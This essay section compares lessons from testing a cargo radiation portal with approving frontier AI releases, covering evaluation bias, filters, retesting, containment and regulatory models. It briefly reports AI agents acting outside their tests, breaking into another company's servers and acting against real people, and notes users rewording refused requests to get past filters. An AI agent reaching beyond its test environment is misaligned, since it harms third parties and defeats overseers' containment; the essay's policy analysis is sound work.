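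## Where lessons from screening equipment fail for frontier AI

Officials' handling of the disputed ASP test is unusually well documented, but the lessons depend on facts about radiation portals, such as who pays for them and what happens when they fail. Frontier AI models differ on several of these points, so the right decision in a similar dispute may be different.

### The government is not the only customer

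The government was able to stop the ASP by refusing to buy it, because hardly anyone else needed a machine for screening cargo at American ports. An AI developer can release a model without public money, so Congress can't block the release with a funding condition.

The difference also affects how much access testers get. A government buyer can make testing a condition of the sale. Testers of AI models get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. A company that dislikes one result can offer less access next time. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, adds that developers can leave a voluntary scheme at any time.

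A defender of the ASP lesson could point out that the US government held back releases in 2026 anyway. ARI (2026), an advocacy group with its own plan for federal AI rules, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" may overstate the frequency, since the best-known examples are Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but both cases show that a government can restrain a company without being its main customer.

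But the ASP condition was useful because a named official had to make a stated finding before the purchase could go ahead, and neither case had such a requirement. Congress could write the same requirement into a law on AI releases, though it would need another way to enforce it.

### A model can fail by being too capable

A weak portal fails because it misses uranium, whereas a frontier model may fail because it can do too much. An ASP vendor who improved the machine's detection moved closer to approval, but a developer who improves a model's hacking skills may move further from approval.

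Easy tests in Nevada made the ASP look more worthy of approval than it was. An easy test of hacking has the opposite effect, because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is and so favors refusal. Testers bias the result towards approval when they make only a half-hearted effort to elicit the model's hacking ability. Reviewers who learned from the ASP to distrust high scores should therefore be at least as suspicious of low scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

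An AI model's dangerous skills are often also its useful ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Mythos Preview. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them. Someone who finds such a flaw can repair it or exploit it. A capability score therefore can't settle an approval by itself, and officials also need to know who will have the model and how well its safeguards work.

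The portal lessons do hold for the safeguards. Like a portal, a filter that blocks dangerous requests can miss some of them and raise false alarms. Suppose it blocks 99% of dangerous requests and 2% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and about 20,000 harmless ones, so nearly all its alarms are false, as they are at a port.

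The comparison between screening equipment and AI filters weakens because someone whose request is refused can usually reword it and try again, whereas a smuggler whose container sets off the alarm may go to prison. A test of an AI filter therefore has to account for repeated attempts.

### The approved model may not be the one people use

A screening portal stays much the same between test and use. Engineers adjusted the ASP's alarm thresholds, but CBP could test the adjusted machine before anyone relied on it. An AI developer may update a model, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards within weeks of a test, and customers may connect it to software the tester never saw. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for models whose capabilities depend on prompts, tools and the systems around them.

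The Council on Foreign Relations article concludes that "point-in-time certification fails for systems that change between measurements". An approval should at least state which version, tools and safeguards it covers. Otherwise, a developer and a regulator who agree about a test result may still disagree about whether it applies to the product on sale. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026), but a developer could change a model many times between two audits.

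The obvious answer is to retest after each important change, as CBP did with the ASP. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of the test to the size of the change. Testers might only send questions to a model after a minor update, but examine its internal workings after a large jump in ability. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that a developer publish new test results when a model is materially more capable than any the developer has deployed before, or when the developer releases a model under materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one.

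The second trigger is a good addition, because a developer can make a product more dangerous without changing the model. The first could miss a series of small updates. If each of ten updates improved a dangerous skill by 3%, the developer might call none of them material, but together they would improve it by 34%. Comparing each update with the last version that an outsider tested would close this gap. Neither trigger covers a powerful tool that a customer adds later, although the risk reports that Anthropic wants every six months might.

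### Rival models as a fallback

The PVT monitors kept screening cargo while the ASP was awaiting approval. Customers who can't get a new AI model can likewise keep using older or rival models. But attackers can use those models too, so although a delay may do customers little harm, it may also do little to prevent attacks.

Epoch AI ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. An official who withholds the leading model may thus delay public access to its level of ability by only a few months, and withholding a model that isn't ahead may not delay access at all. These averages describe overall ability,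 though, and a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or more slowly.

A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners before its public release, and they used it to find and fix flaws in software. The old portals protected the ports during the ASP's delay without anyone planning for it, but a delay in releasing an AI model needs a plan that names who will repair what and by when.

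The advice to compare a new technology with what is already in use still applies to frontier AI, but the official needs to know both what honest users would lose during a delay and what attackers could still get in the meantime.

### Six years of testing and seven weeks in the lead

ASP testing ran from 2005 to 2011. AI models replace one another much faster. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. At that pace, about 45 models would have taken the lead during the six years of ASP testing. An official who waited six years for a clear result would be ruling on a model that almost nobody still used.

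The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. A model that loses the lead may be only slightly worse than its successor, and people keep using it. A delay also may not necessarily change who is ahead if every leading developer faces the same review, although a foreign rival might avoid it. A model's useful life is therefore a better guide to how long a review can last than its time in the lead.

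Much of the six years spent on the ASP went to arguments, repairs and waiting for decisions rather than to measurement. DNDO ran the formal tests of 2007 in about two months, and CBP's first trial at working ports exposed the excess alarms in two weeks. A government laboratory can save time by keeping its test ready and running it on each new model, as UK AISI does with its simulated networks.

Testers often get less time than they need. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers' time before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days, and that longer periods let testers design new tests and correct faulty ones. A few weeks seems a realistic aim if the standard, the staff and the access agreement are in place before the model arrives. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that the usual federal rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI. A legislature could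 reduce that problem by settling the review procedure in advance and letting experts update the tests.

### What withholding a release does not stop

An ASP in a warehouse did nothing, but an AI model that the government keeps off the market can still write code and do research for its developer, and thieves can steal it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) said that no AI company then had security likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Companies may have improved their security since, but blocking a model's release does nothing to make them improve it.

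Lawmakers could extend the rules to models that companies use internally. Anthropic's framework would require developers' risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies its standard to models "made available or used" in commerce. Rules on internal use would be hard to enforce without inspections, because outsiders can see a release but not what a company's staff do with a model.

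Belfield suggests going further and requiring approval before a company trains its largest models. That would restrain a dangerous model before anyone could use or steal it. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the regulator would have to judge it partly by the computing power the company planned to use. Belfield accepts that computing power is only a proxy for danger. Test results from the previous model would help the regulator predict how dangerous the new one would be, but they wouldn't establish it.

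Published weights create the opposite difficulty, because an official who allows their release can't reverse it. Mark and Scher treat training a model, publishing its weights and offering access through the developer's computers as separate things to approve. The same test result can justify offering access through the developer's computers without justifying publication of the weights.

Suppose a test leaves a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, and releasing a safe model brings 20 units of benefit. If the developer hosts the model and can shut it off quickly, an unsafe release might lose 50 units. Approval then yields an average of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 50 = 16.5 units. If people can download the weights and an unsafe release would lose 1,000 units, approval yields an average of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −31 units.

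The advice to start with a few machines therefore applies to hosted models but not to published weights. Even with hosting, the developer has to notice a problem in time, so the official should ask for evidence of monitoring before relying on a quick shutdown.

### The test itself can do harm

The Nevada tests used real uranium and plutonium, so DNDO ran them at a guarded site. The danger came from these materials, and the portals could only measure their radiation. An AI agent, by contrast, can act on computers outside the test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Agents in UK AISI's cyber challenge also acted against real people or organisations.

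Another lesson from the ASP is that equipment should be tested under realistic conditions before approval. For an AI agent, this can make the test itself dangerous, because realistic conditions may include the open internet and real software, which give the agent ways to do damage. A sealed simulation is safer but provides weaker evidence of how the agent will behave in use.

An official who orders a retest therefore also accepts a risk. In the earlier worked example, a rigorous retest was worth 48.8 units more than refusal. Suppose the retest also has a 5% chance of causing an incident as harmful as releasing an unsafe product, a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss of 50 units makes the retest worth 1.2 units less than refusal, so the official should refuse approval rather than order a retest. If the chance is 1%, the retest is still worth 38.8 units more than refusal.

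Testers also create risk because they often need a model with its safeguards off. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious tester could use such a model for a cyber-attack, and that leaked details of the safeguards could help others get round them. They think companies can manage most of this risk with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, staff screening and secure rooms for reading documents. Anthropic's framework would require outside testers to maintain security that matches their access.

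Dangerous tests are not new, since pilots fly unproven aircraft and volunteers take unproven drugs. Cancelling a test leaves most of the danger in place if the developer's own staff keep using the model. The sensible change is to review containment along with the test plan. Before the first run, someone who doesn't work for the developer should find out what the agents can reach, who is watching them and how quickly that person can stop them.

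### Aircraft and medicines as alternative models

Portals are a poor guide to some decisions about frontier AI because the government was buying them. Aircraft and medicines seem to be better guides because a private company needs government permission to sell them.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes rules modelled on the FAA's certification of aircraft designs. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. Under that plan, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the outside evaluator can't block anything.

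*Certified Safe* (2024), by Cole Salvador, works out an aircraft-style scheme in more detail. A developer would have to pass a series of approval gates, each linked to one or two key documents. According to a summary of the proposal, such gates fit the phases of AI development well, and the burden would be small because only the most expensive models would need approval.

Aircraft approval suits a product that changes, because a manufacturer needs approval for major changes to a certified design and the regulator can ground aircraft that are already flying. It also suits the risk that a model acts without authorisation, which resembles a plane that doesn't respond properly to its pilot. It fits misuse less well, because an airworthiness test mainly assesses whether a plane is safe in the hands of a competent crew and provides little information about what a hijacker could do with it.

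The idea of approving AI models like medicines appealed to the White House for a time. In May 2026, its economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that models should be released once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). About two weeks later, President Trump postponed signing an AI order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The order he signed in June included no such approval process.

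The FRONTIER Act comes closer to medicine's standard. It defines protection against catastrophic risk as acceptable if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. Weighing benefits against risk is better than asking whether the model is safe, because the same skill can both repair and attack a network. But a drug trial measures the benefit for a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. A developer could claim almost any benefit, much as DNDO assumed that the ASP would identify uranium 95% of the time. The official should accept only benefits that someone has measured, or at least say which benefits are guesses.

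Regulators of frontier AI could not copy medicine's timetable. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, longer than the whole ASP testing programme. The Cato Institute objects that the FDA can order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons, and that an AI equivalent would probably punish companies the government disliked. The dispute over Fable 5 makes that worry hard to dismiss, although the worry also applies to aircraft-style approval.

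Anthropic's framework offers several ways to limit such abuse. One would let the agency act only on listed violations, and another would require it to go to court. The listed violations include too little time or access for the outside evaluator, so a weak test would count against the developer, as it did when the government was the customer. But the agency could not act on its own assessment of the danger. If government testers found a risk the outside evaluator had missed, officials would have to show that something was wrong with the evaluation.

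Making a government body the evaluator would largely solve this, and the framework calls that the ideal. MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer also favours government testers, because he thinks private ones lack the capacity and security clearances to replace them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance. The framework exempts companies that earn at most $500 million a year from AI and spend at most $1 billion on AI research. That protects start-ups, but the cost of complying would burden a rival just above either limit more than it would burden Anthropic.

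On balance, a regulator would do better to borrow its procedure from aircraft approval, by requiring fresh approval for major changes, and its criteria from medicine approval, by weighing measured benefits against likely misuse. Neither approach does much about a model that is dangerous before release. For that, Mark and Scher point to nuclear reactors, whose developers need one permit to build and another to operate. Amodei himself thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, in which case a test of the finished model could come too late.

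### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from screening equipment | Does it carry over? | What it means for a frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Define a pass before the test | Yes | Settle which dangers count, and how much is too much |
| Give the number of runs with every percentage | Yes | The arithmetic is the same |
| Separate the tester from whoever gains from approval | Yes | The tester also needs a right of access to the model |
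| Report missed threats and false alarms together | With changes | Apply this to safeguards, and allow for repeated attempts |
| Work out which way a test's faults lean | With changes | A weak effort to find a dangerous skill favours approval |
| Compare the product with what is already in use | With changes | Include what attackers can get from rival models |
| Retest after important changes | With changes | Include new tools and weaker safeguards |
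| Test under realistic conditions | With changes | Have an outsider check the containment first |
| Start with a small deployment | With changes | Do this only while the developer hosts the model |
| Withhold public money until there is proof | No, except for government purchases | Use a legal power over release |
| Wait years for a clear result | No | Plan for weeks, and use them to repair weaknesses |
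| Assume that an unapproved product does no harm | No | Cover internal use and theft as well |
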